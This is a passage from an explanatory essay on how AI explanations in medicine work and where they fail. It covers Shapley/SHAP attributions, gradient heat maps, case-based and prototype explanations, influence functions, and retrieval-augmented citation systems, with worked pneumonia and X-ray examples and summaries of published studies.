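The uniqueness result holds only once someone has decided how to calculate v(S). Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the software has to fill in the features that are not in *S*. It can take their values from a single reference patient, but more commonly it draws them from many past patients and averages the resulting scores. With the second method, the designer also has to decide how to handle correlated features.

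A second model gives 10 points plus 40 for high lactate and ignores oxygen. Half of the past patients had high lactate, and the same half had low oxygen, so the average score is 30. A new patient with both findings scores 50, which leaves the 20 points above the average to divide between the two findings.

The software can break the correlation between oxygen and lactate by filling in the lactate value from any past patient, whatever that patient's oxygen level. Adding the new patient's low oxygen level then leaves the expected score at 30, so lactate gets all 20 points and oxygen gets 0. Or the software can keep the correlation by drawing only on past patients with the same oxygen level as the new patient. All of them had high lactate, so adding the oxygen level raises the expected score to 50 before the software uses the new patient's lactate value. Whichever finding is added first gets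 the 20 points, so each gets 10 when the software averages over both orders.

Both results are Shapley values and meet all three conditions. 20 and 0 is the better answer to the model question, because the model never reads the oxygen value. A doctor who saw 10 points for oxygen might wrongly think that correcting a mistyped oxygen reading would change the score. But breaking the correlation means running the model on patients with low oxygen and normal lactate, who never occurred in the data, and a more complicated model could return almost anything for them. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the correlation kept and offered the version that breaks it as an approximation. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), the most common implementation breaks the correlation. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) confirms that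 SHAP values for redundant features depend on the filling-in rule, so readers of a SHAP chart need to know which rule was used.

Correlation causes a further problem when the hospital retrains its model. On the same past patients, a model that gave 40 points for low oxygen and ignored lactate would make identical predictions. The attributions for the new patient would be:

| Model | Correlation | Lactate | Oxygen |
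|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 40 for high lactate | Broken | 20 | 0 |
| 10 + 40 for high lactate | Kept | 10 | 10 |
| 10 + 40 for low oxygen | Broken | 0 | 20 |
| 10 + 40 for low oxygen | Kept | 10 | 10 |

Which of these models the hospital gets may depend on the random numbers used in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated in this way, no method can at once rank every feature, reflect the particular model and give the same ranking after retraining. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In its lending example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. When the model is retrained 20 times, income can be the top factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half, so the reason a bank gives a rejected applicant could depend on chance.

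Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the SHAP values, which makes the ranking less than 1% likely to reverse and reports interchangeable features as tied. This seems right for a researcher who wants to know which features carry information about pneumonia deaths. It helps less with the model question, because the average describes all the models and only one of them scored the patient. The theorem also concerns a feature's importance over a whole dataset, not its share in one patient's score.

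### How a heat map marks an image

Removing or replacing parts of an image thousands of times is slow, so many heat maps use gradients instead. A gradient measures how much an output would respond to a very small change in some quantity. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients in convolutional networks, which scan an image for visual patterns. Each layer produces a set of grids, called feature maps, each of which records where one pattern appears.

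Grad-CAM uses the last layer that retains spatial information. It calculates the gradient of the score for a chosen output, such as "pneumonia", with respect to every cell of every feature map in that layer. It averages the gradients over each map to get that map's weight. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero, so that only regions that raise the score remain. The result is stretched over the original image to produce the coloured overlay that a radiologist sees.

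In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the final grid was only 14 by 14 cells. A heat map on a chest X-ray can therefore show that the model responded to the lower left lung, but not whether it responded to cloudiness in the lung, the edge of a rib or a mark on the film. Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, a finer-grained gradient method, to get sharper pictures. They also showed that Grad-CAM was good at locating objects in photographs. This is useful, but a map can outline a dog because dogs stand out, even if the network relied on something else.

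Randomisation tests address this weakness. If a heat map describes what a network has learned, scrambling the network's trained parameters should change the map a great deal. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that some popular methods produced much the same map from a scrambled network as from a trained one. Plain Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant, failed. Some of the failing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which would explain why they looked convincing. Passing shows only that a map depends on the trained network, not that it describes the network accurately.

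### Would changing the input change the score?

*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an explanation, which describes facts about a model, from an interpretation, which is the meaning someone assigns to that description. "Lactate has a Shapley value of 30" is a fact about a calculation. Many readers will interpret it as "lactate mattered, so changing the lactate entry would change the score". That interpretation is still a claim about the model, and taking it as a claim about the patient's body is a separate mistake.

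For the original pneumonia formula, the interpretation gives the right direction of change but the wrong amount. Entering a normal lactate value would lower the score from 67 to 27, a drop of 40 points, but the chart shows 30. Entering normal values for both lactate and oxygen would lower the score by 60 points, which does match the sum of their Shapley values.

Feature attribution can also fail completely. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes/no inputs, A and B.

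Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs, A and B. If A is yes, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is no, the output is 1.5 when B is yes and −0.5 when B is no. For a case where both are yes, changing B does nothing and changing A raises the output to 1.5. Yet if all four combinations are equally common, A gets a Shapley value of 0 and B gets 0.25. Fixing A first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing B first raises it to 1.25, and fixing A then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. A's Shapley value is the average of this gain and loss, so it is 0 even though A is the only input that could change this output on its own.

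Létoffé and colleagues blame the use of average outputs for v(S), not Shapley's method of division. Their corrected scores depend instead on whether a set of inputs guarantees the prediction. In the example, A alone guarantees an output of 1 and B alone does not.

### The impossibility theorems

A small counterexample does not show how often the inference fails in realistic models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over a set of reference cases. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up separate contributions from each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP has both properties, at least in the version that breaks correlations. Integrated Gradients,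 a method for neural networks that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual case, also has both under mild conditions.

One feature is enough to show the core of the argument. Suppose a model adds up separate contributions from each feature, and lactate contributes 40 points at the patient's value and 10 points on average over the reference patients. Any complete and linear method must then give lactate 30 points. But near the patient's value, the contribution could rise with lactate, fall with it or stay flat, because changes at distant lactate values can keep the average at 10. A doctor who sees only the 30 cannot tell which of these models produced it.

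The theorem expresses this as a limit on any rule that uses the attribution alone to choose between two hypotheses about how the output responds to a feature near the case, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The rule's specificity is how often it keeps the first hypothesis when that one is true, and its sensitivity is how often it rejects the first when the second is true. Measured on the least favourable models, the two can never add up to more than 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves with 0.5 for each.

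The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the case, and some reference cases must lie outside that neighbourhood but within the feature's range. Second, the kind of model must be flexible enough to combine the local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and their attributions do show how the output responds. The theorem also doesn't cover the pneumonia formula, because its inputs take only two values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the version of SHAP that keeps correlations, but did not prove one.

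The theorem covers every network that could exist, but the least favourable ones may be rare among those that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could show two things: whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The results suggest that the problem the theorem describes also arises in trained networks, though these were small benchmark datasets and the error rate for a hospital model could be different.

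People have trouble with the same inference. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked online workers, 20 per group, whether raising a particular feature would raise a model's output. Those who saw SHAP values answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% for those who saw no explanation and 69% for those who saw LIME. LIME's advantage makes sense because its coefficients estimate how the output changes near the case. In the pneumonia example, the narrow LIME fit gave lactate 40, exactly the drop that a normal entry would cause. The participants were not experts, but doctors could not tell from their knowledge of lactate how a particular model responds to it.

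The mistake also appears in published research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. A value near zero does not show this, because positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they did for A.

Someone who wants to know whether a change would alter the score can make the change and run the model again. This takes a single run for one patient and one laboratory value, but broader questions take more. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. A computer can do this quickly for many models. An interface that let the doctor edit the lactate entry would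 answer the question more directly than a SHAP chart.

### Finding faults in a model

The best practical case for attribution comes from developers who use it to look for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training, which would ordinarily count as good validation. LIME showed that it was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program's accuracy fell to 57% on a new collection of religious and atheist websites.

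A second version, trained after the researchers removed many such words, scored lower on the held-back posts (89%) but higher on the websites (69%). Someone who looked only at the first test would have chosen the worse program. Most online workers who saw explanations from both programs picked the better one. In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning improved the faulty program by marking words for deletion. The experiment had three rounds, each with new workers, who spent an average of 3.6 minutes on the task.

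In a better-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's highlights, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The fault was large and easy to recognise, and no comparison group looked at the predictions a second time without the highlights. Even so, validation on similar photographs would miss this kind of fault.

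Attribution is better for finding possible faults than for confirming them or ruling them out, so these successes do not conflict with Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, in which SHAP was close to useless for telling whether a model was sensitive to a feature. A developer who sees "Posting" near the top of a list needs only a reason to investigate, and can then remove the word and measure what happens. If it was a false alarm, the developer loses an hour or so. Declaring a model free of faults because nothing odd appears on the list is much riskier, since an input with an attribution of zero can still affect the output.

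Faults are also easier to see across many cases. Chen and colleagues corrupted a dataset by replacing some people's ages with the average age, and asked whether a model had learned from the corrupted version. They first trained a computer program to answer this question from SHAP values. It was right 63% of the time with values from one case, 84% with ten cases and almost always with 100. Human participants then saw plots of SHAP values from 1,000 cases and answered 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for people who saw only the model's predictions. LIME reached only 48% here, although it had done best on the question about changing a feature, so a method that works well for one question can work poorly for another.

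A doctor who sees one chart at a time could easily overlook a single odd entry, such as the ward code from which the pneumonia model took most of its points. A developer who plotted the attributions of several thousand patients would see the ward code near the top again and again. In *SoK*, a review of explanation methods in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) make a similar case for giving explanations to the people who build models. Their tutorial uses explanations to find and remove misleading features from a system that detects network attacks, but it also includes cases in which the explanations would lead a designer to the wrong conclusion. Only about 22% of the work they reviewed was meant to help designers, while 58% was meant to help the people who use the models' outputs.

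### Thirteen methods on the same heart tracings

When a developer pools attributions, the choice of attribution method can determine the result. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) trained four networks to read electrocardiograms, one for each of four heart conditions, and applied 13 gradient-based methods to them. All four networks were accurate. For each condition, medical guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat a cardiologist should inspect. The study pooled the attributions from many correctly diagnosed heartbeats and measured how much fell within that part.

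The methods' results differed most for ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Cardiologists look for it in the ST segment, a fairly flat stretch of the tracing after the tall spike of each beat. A method called layer-wise relevance propagation put 4.6% of its attribution there. A variant that uses only the signal's sign, not its height, put 63.8% there, while random attribution would have put 38.1%. Both methods were applied to the same network and recordings, so the difference must come from the methods. Many of them multiply by the height of the signal or compare it with a baseline, which gives tall spikes more attribution whatever the network has learned.

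This bias was hard to notice in conditions where the tall part of the beat is also the diagnostic part. In one of these, the method that had given the ST segment almost no attribution put 97% of its attribution in the right place. Nine of the 13 methods, including both versions of SHAP tested, did worse than chance in at least one condition. The variant that used only the sign had a better worst-condition result than any other method, and was well above chance in all four conditions.

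Pooling therefore gives attribution a more credible use than a single heat map does. It exposed a systematic bias that would be hard to recognise on any one tracing, and it identified a simple correction. Gumpfer and colleagues say that they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. If the ischaemia network had ignored the ST segment, the method that gave the 4.6% figure would have been more accurate. They also tested only one network design and four conditions.

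Asking experts which method they prefer would not resolve such a disagreement. Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026), in *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning*, had software experts evaluate LIME and SHAP explanations of a model that finds reports of design problems in software. The experts considered both useful but generally preferred LIME because it was clearer and easier to use. Clarity and ease of use are good reasons to choose a display, but they do not show which method describes the model better. Before showing doctors heat maps next to heart tracings, a hospital would learn more by testing several methods on each condition it expects to diagnose than by asking doctors which method they prefer.

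## Explanations that cite similar cases and training data

Feature attribution explains a score using only the patient's own record. A doctor who asks about the score of 67 could instead see the files of earlier patients as supporting data. "Supporting data" can mean examples that shaped the model during training or examples that give a reader reason to believe the output, and a past case may fit only one of these meanings.

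Suppose the training data include a woman with high lactate and low oxygen whom a clerk recorded as dead, although she went home after a week. The error raised the scores of similar patients, including the present patient's 67, so a doctor who found it in her file would have a reason to doubt that score. A man with almost the same findings died last month, after training had ended. His death had no effect on the model, but it is some evidence that the present patient is in danger. The woman's case therefore helps answer the model question, which is why the model gave this score, while the man's helps answer the grounds question, which is whether there is good reason to believe it.

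### How a search finds similar patients

Retrieval, the search for similar stored cases, starts from a representation, which is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from each input on the way to its output. Designers often take the list from the last layer before the output. The software calculates it for every stored patient and for the new one, then ranks the stored patients by distance. A common choice is Euclidean distance:

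d(x, z) = √ Σ [gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(z)]²

Here *x* is the new patient, *z* is a stored patient and gᵢ is the *i*-th number in the representation. If each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) for the new patient and (3.6, 4.8) for the stored one, the differences would be 0.6 and 0.8 and the distance would be 1. Cosine similarity, another common measure, treats the two lists as vectors and compares their directions, ignoring their magnitudes.

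The designer picks the network and layer used to compare patients, and training sets the numbers, so no doctor decides which patients count as similar. Two patients may be matched because they have the same illness or because they came from the same ward. If the list of similar patients comes from the model that made the prediction, it at least gives some information about that model. Hou and Wang's display of similar patients won some clinicians' trust, but they tuned a separate network for the search, and the mortality model might group patients differently.

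### Showing only the cases that agree

Suppose that, before anyone had settled on a diagnosis, another model read the patient's chest X-ray and returned "pneumonia". Heart failure can also cloud the lungs on an X-ray, and it needs different treatment. The ten nearest stored X-rays are these, and the screen has room for five:

| Rank | Distance | Recorded diagnosis | Shown if the search requires pneumonia | Shown if the search ignores diagnosis |
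|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Heart failure | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 | Pneumonia | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1.2 | Pneumonia | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 1.4 | Heart failure | No | Yes |
| 5 | 1.5 | Pneumonia | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 1.7 | Pneumonia | Yes | No |
| 7 | 1.8 | Pneumonia | Yes | No |
| 8 | 2.0 | Pneumonia | No | No |
| 9 | 2.1 | Pneumonia | No | No |
| 10 | 2.3 | Pneumonia | No | No |

A search restricted to the predicted diagnosis shows five cases of pneumonia out of five and leaves out the nearest case. A search that ignores the diagnosis shows three cases of pneumonia and two of heart failure. Every case in the restricted search is real and fairly similar, but a doctor would naturally misread five out of five as the share of the most similar cases that were pneumonia. If the model had predicted heart failure for the same X-ray, the restricted search would have shown five cases of heart failure.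 The agreement comes from the search rule, so it isn't evidence that the prediction is right.

Hou and Wang's search worked this way, so every prediction of death came with three patients who had died, although only about 10% of the 33,954 patients in the training data had died.

Choosing the nearest cases regardless of diagnosis can still hide a rival diagnosis. If the two heart failure cases had ranked eighth and ninth, the first five would again all have been pneumonia. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes another option, called neutral decision support, which shows the nearest case from every class and withholds the model's prediction. The doctor then always sees a rival diagnosis, but a single unusual case of heart failure gets as much space as the eight cases of pneumonia. A screen could avoid both problems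 by showing the nearest few cases regardless of diagnosis, along with a count of each diagnosis among the nearest ten or fifty.

The search rule can also change which agreeing cases appear. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tests a rule that favours examples typical of the predicted class. The neighbours it selected lay an average of 4.14 from the centre of that class, compared with 5.55 for ordinary nearest neighbours. A textbook case of pneumonia is easy to recognise, but a doctor may learn less from it about a borderline X-ray than from a less typical neighbour.

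Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested the effect of one-sided displays on 60 people without special training. Each participant saw 30 photographs of birds, each with a classifier's answer and five example photographs, and accepted or rejected the answer. For 33 participants, all five examples came from the predicted species. The other 27 saw one example from each of the five species that the classifier rated most likely. This second group rejected 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 22% in the first group, but also accepted fewer of the correct answers (80% compared with 91%).

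Overall accuracy rose from 55% to 65%, but Nguyen and colleagues had used equal numbers of right and wrong answers in the test, and the classifier was normally right 89% of the time. If people behaved the same way at that rate, the rivals would help them catch about 31 more errors in every 1,000 answers but lead them to reject about 99 more correct ones. That would not be worthwhile for naming birds, but it could be in a hospital, where rejecting a correct answer may only require a second look and accepting a wrong one may lead to the wrong treatment.

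### Why doctors find cases familiar

Doctors learn much of their work from cases, so they need little instruction in how to read one. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) tested this with 11 physicians and three medical students, who classified single heartbeats from electrocardiograms. The system retrieved the 50 nearest beats, regardless of label, and predicted the most common label among them. The participants could see the count for each label and overlay the tracings. For comparison, they also used LIME highlights on the tracing.

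Ten of the 14 participants discussed the neighbours in clinical terms, such as the width of the main spike. In one case, most of the neighbours were normal beats, so the system classified the new beat as normal. One participant correctly overruled it after noticing that the new beat and the abnormal neighbours lacked a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, which the normal neighbours had. A display showing only neighbours that matched the system's answer would have hidden the abnormal beats the participant used for this comparison.

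Participants agreed with 73% of the wrong predictions when shown the highlights and 48% when shown the neighbours. Agreement with correct predictions was similar for the two displays (64% with the highlights and 70% with the neighbours). These results from doctors are encouraging, although each person saw only four wrong predictions per display and individuals varied a lot. Because the neighbours were a different form of explanation and also included disagreeing cases, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the disagreement.

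### When the model's likeness is not the expert's

Familiarity helps only if the expert can see why the cases are similar. Some participants in the heartbeat experiment could not, and some thought the neighbours were mislabelled. The physicians who labelled the beats had also seen the beats before and after, which the model and the participants could not see. One type of abnormal beat made up only 2.7% of the training data, so the search often returned poor matches for it. The participants didn't realise that the rarity of these beats was the cause until the researchers told them. The clinicians in Hou and Wang's study had similar complaints, and some wanted closer matches on the main reason for admission.

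A very accurate classifier can still be bad at finding cases that help people. Liu and colleagues trained a network that told normal chest X-rays from pneumonia with 97% accuracy. They then asked online workers to classify X-rays. With each X-ray, they showed the normal example and the pneumonia example that were most similar according to the network, but not the network's prediction. The workers were right 64% of the time, about the same as with random examples of each class (66%). On photographs of butterflies and moths, people did worse with the network's most similar examples (61%) than with random ones (78%).

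Liu and colleagues addressed this by training the network both to classify the images and to match about 2,000 human judgements about which of two X-rays looked more like a third. When workers saw this network's nearest examples, their accuracy rose to 79% on X-rays and 95% on butterflies and moths. None of the workers had medical training, and a radiologist may see likenesses that they missed, so a hospital that copied the method would need similarity judgements from radiologists.

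It would be easier to leave the classifier alone and search for similar cases with a separate network that imitates human judgements of similarity. Liu and colleagues object that this is persuasion rather than justification, because the examples come from a different representation than the one behind the prediction. They are right if the examples are meant to explain the model's prediction. If they are meant as evidence for the doctor to weigh, it matters much less which network found them, as long as the search doesn't leave out cases that contradict the prediction.

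Liu and colleagues' own results show why that condition matters. When they paired the nearest example from the predicted class with the *farthest* example from the other class, workers' accuracy on X-rays rose to 90%. This display makes the predicted class look right, and the prediction usually was right. When the network was wrong, the display would push people just as strongly towards the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues used it only to test their representation and do not recommend it in practice.

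### Models that calculate from stored examples

Prototype models are a kind of case-based reasoning, in which likeness to stored examples produces the output. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, describe how ProtoPNet, an early model of this kind for images, works:

1. A network turns the image into a grid, with one list of numbers for each region.
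2. The model compares every region with each prototype, which is a representation of part of a training image, and keeps the closest match.
3. A final layer multiplies each match by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class.

If a cloudy patch in the new X-ray had a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype patch from an earlier pneumonia patient, and that prototype had a weight of 2, the match would add 1.8 to the score for pneumonia.

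The design need not reduce accuracy much. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison on bird photographs, ProtoPNet was right 81% of the time, a later prototype model 87%, and an ordinary network 86%. These results support Rudin's view that designers can build some interpretability into image models.

A complete explanation may still be too long to read. ProtoPNet has about 2,000 prototypes for 200 species of bird, and displays usually show the ten strongest matches. Davoodi and colleagues tested whether the top matches alone produced the same decision as the full set of prototypes. Relatively few were enough for ProtoPNet. In a related model, ProtoPool, the top ten gave the same decision only 12% of the time, and the top 100 of its 202 prototypes only 39%. Ten examples from ProtoPool would therefore be part of the calculation but usually not enough to account for the decision.

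The more serious problem is that people often don't think the matched images look alike. Davoodi and colleagues showed online workers pairs of image regions that six prototype models had matched in photographs of birds, cars and animals. The workers judged at most 43% of any model's pairs to be similar, and 40% of ProtoPNet's. Yet they found 95% of the best model's prototypes acceptable on their own, so the pictures were mostly clear enough. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, reproduces a case in which a model gave similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.99 to bird parts that may look quite different to a person, and describes the gap between model scores and human perception as unresolved.

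People could nevertheless predict ProtoPNet's answer 96% of the time when shown its ten strongest matches, each with a class number and a confidence figure. Davoodi and colleagues used only images for which ten matches were enough. Participants could have made many of these predictions by reading the class numbers next to the highest confidence figures, without seeing any likeness between the patches. A prototype model makes the last step of the calculation easy to follow, but the similarity score still comes from a black box. A radiologist who cannot see why two patches match cannot judge whether the match is a good reason for the diagnosis.

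### Estimating what one training example did

Neither a near neighbour nor a prototype tells the doctor how the score would change if a particular patient had been missing from the training data. The obvious way to find out is to remove the patient and train the model again, but doing this for every patient would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from statistics into machine learning. For the output f(x) that a model gives a new patient *x*, removing training example *z* has roughly this effect:

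change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and L(z) is the loss, a measure of the model's error on *z*. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters change, and so how strongly the rest of the data constrain them. Koh and Liang mostly apply the formula to the loss on a test case with a known answer, but the reasoning is the same.

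A model with one parameter, which gives every patient the same risk, shows how the formula works. It learns from 100 patients, 67 of whom died, by minimising half the squared error, so it returns 0.67, or a score of 67 out of 100. For a patient who died (recorded as 1), ∇L is 0.67 − 1 = −0.33, while ∇f and *H* are both 1. The formula gives a change of −0.0033 when this patient is removed, which lowers the score from 67 to 66.67. Retraining on the other 99 patients gives 66/99, also 66.67 to two decimal places. Removing a survivor would raise the score by about 0.67, twice as much. The most influential patients are therefore the survivors, whose outcomes count against a prediction of death. A list headed "most influential patients" could easily mislead a doctor who took it for a list of supporting cases.

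Influence also differs from nearness in other ways. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that some 7s in the training data made it less confident that a new 7 was a 7. A search for near examples with the same label would not show this effect.

The formula assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss, and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Some simple statistical models meet these conditions, and for them the estimates closely match the results of retraining. Neural networks usually don't, because their loss has many low points and developers often stop training early.

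Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the estimated effects of removing training examples with the actual effects. In a very small network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 when training included a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without the penalty. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. Accuracy also varied with the test case, so a method that worked for one patient might fail for the next.

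Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) reply in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the estimates are fairly accurate for a different procedure, in which someone adjusts the existing network to forget an example while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. Retraining from scratch can settle on different parameters for reasons unrelated to the missing example. This is a good defence of the method for developers, who could use it to find the woman whom the clerk recorded as dead and then check her file. But the method doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model would have predicted if she had never been in the data.

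### Tracing the output of large language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to large language models, which learn from text to predict the next word, and adopted Bae and colleagues' interpretation. Results from 2025 were mixed on whether influence methods can find the passages from which a model learned a fact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found a document supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found that an influence method was worse than keyword search at finding text that stated the fact.

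Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test on smaller models. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", they removed the training sentences that mentioned both names. For rarer names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one. They trained a second model on the rest and studied only the facts that the original model had learned and the second had not. The removed sentences must have mattered for these facts, at least as a group. But for the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact contained both names, and 66% contained just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

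The estimates may still have been right. Many sentences about Paris could make a model more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital, even if they don't state that Paris is the capital of France. Those sentences would have influenced the output without giving anyone a reason to believe it. A reader who wants to check the fact needs a sentence that states it, and keyword search may be a better way to find one.

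The method did better on some rules of grammar. For one construction, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained it, but for words like "himself" the figure was at most 30%, while keyword search found relevant sentences every time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Sindlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested influence more directly. It reports that removing the most influential indirect examples of a grammatical rule hurt the model more than removing the same number of random sentences. This is good evidence that the rankings are informative about groups of examples, but the retraining took about 5,700 hours of GPU time.

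Few users could run such a check, and different methods can give different accounts of the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim about the data and ignore negative results from the others. For example, a developer accused of relying on a newspaper's articles could try several methods and publish only the results from the one that ranked those articles low.

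## Explanations that cite documents and patient records

An earlier patient's file shows what happened to one person, while a clinical trial or guideline covers many. Doctors already consult trials and guidelines when they disagree with each other. A system can also cite the patient's own record, which may hold years of notes that nobody has time to reread.

### How clinicians check a colleague's advice

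In *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*, Yang and colleagues (2023) began by asking how clinicians check one another's suggestions. According to a Cornell University release on Newswise, they interviewed nine doctors from a range of specialties and three clinical librarians. When doctors disagreed about what to do, they looked up trials and case studies and considered how good each one was and how closely it matched the patient. Many also wanted to know whether clinical trials had validated the decision tool itself, which is rare.

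The researchers then built a prototype that imitates this habit. It shows the patient's history and test results on one side of the screen, and the system's diagnosis or treatment suggestion on the other, followed by relevant studies with a short summary of each. GPT-3, an early large language model, found and summarised the studies, which could support or contradict the suggestion. Yang told Healio that the team made versions for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care (*AI offers medical advice to clinicians like a colleague*, 2023). Clinicians found the studies easy to understand and preferred them to an explanation of how the model works.

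That is a stated preference from a qualitative study, so it doesn't show that the clinicians would have rejected more of the system's mistakes. *Clinical Evidence Engine* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier project that also involved Yang, offers some evidence about the reason for the preference. It cites research in which clinicians distrusted predictions even when they fully understood how the model had correctly produced them. Understanding the model didn't give these clinicians grounds for accepting its predictions. Medicine ranks randomised trials and systematic reviews above single case reports, and a model's prediction has no place in that ranking.

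The model didn't use the studies that the prototype shows beside its suggestion, so they don't explain how the model reached it. This makes the display post-hoc as well as evidence-citing. Yang and colleagues also saw a risk that clinicians would lose skills by relying on such a tool, and an opportunity to offer literature alone where there are too few patients to train a predictive model.

### From a question to a linked source

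Finding the right study is difficult because clinical questions are specific. Medical schools teach students to break a question into a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. Hou and colleagues give the example of a question about the risk of catheter infection in adult intensive care patients who receive one antiseptic instead of another. Typing the whole question into PubMed, the main database of medical research, returned no results.

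Clinical Evidence Engine used a language model to match such questions to trial reports, and marked the population, intervention and outcome in each abstract so that a doctor could quickly see whether the trial fitted the patient. It distinguished relevant from irrelevant abstracts with more than 99% accuracy, but the researchers had assembled the test questions from phrases in the abstracts themselves, and a doctor's own wording would match them less closely. In one run, the system accepted 24 of 3,964 irrelevant pairs of questions and abstracts. At the same rate, a search through 100,000 irrelevant abstracts would produce about 600 false matches.

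Most newer systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant text and passes it to a language model before the model writes its answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, describe a system of this kind called CORA, which answers questions about skin disease:

1. In advance, software cuts the documents into passages and calculates a list of numbers for each one, much as a search for similar patients does. CORA's library holds 72 guidelines, a standard textbook and 7,936 case reports.
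2. When a question arrives, a language model decides which collections to search and whether to split the question into two or three narrower queries.
3. The software retrieves the 50 passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query.
4. The language model judges whether these passages are sufficient. If not, it identifies what is missing and rewrites the query, at most twice.
5. A separate ranking model picks the ten best passages.
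6. Another language model receives the question and the ten numbered passages, with instructions to answer only from them and to list the numbers of those it used.
7. The interface displays the listed passages next to the answer.

Any of these steps can fail. The search favours passages about the same subject as the question, but these may not contain the answer. CORA classified its passages as sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 benchmark questions, even though the questions came from standard medical tests. In step 6, the language model itself lists what it used, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the list is accurate.

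### Four tests of a citation

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. For a clinical system, an adequate source is one that applies to this patient. A fourth question is whether the source influenced the output.

Suppose a system advises a particular drug for the pneumonia patient and cites a trial. The trial may not exist. It may have measured the length of hospital stays, while the system's claim is about deaths. It may have found fewer deaths but excluded people with asthma, which this patient has. Or it may exist, support the claim and apply to this patient, but have had no effect on the advice because the language model had already learned to recommend the drug during training. Existence, support and applicability bear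 on the grounds question, while influence bears on the model question.

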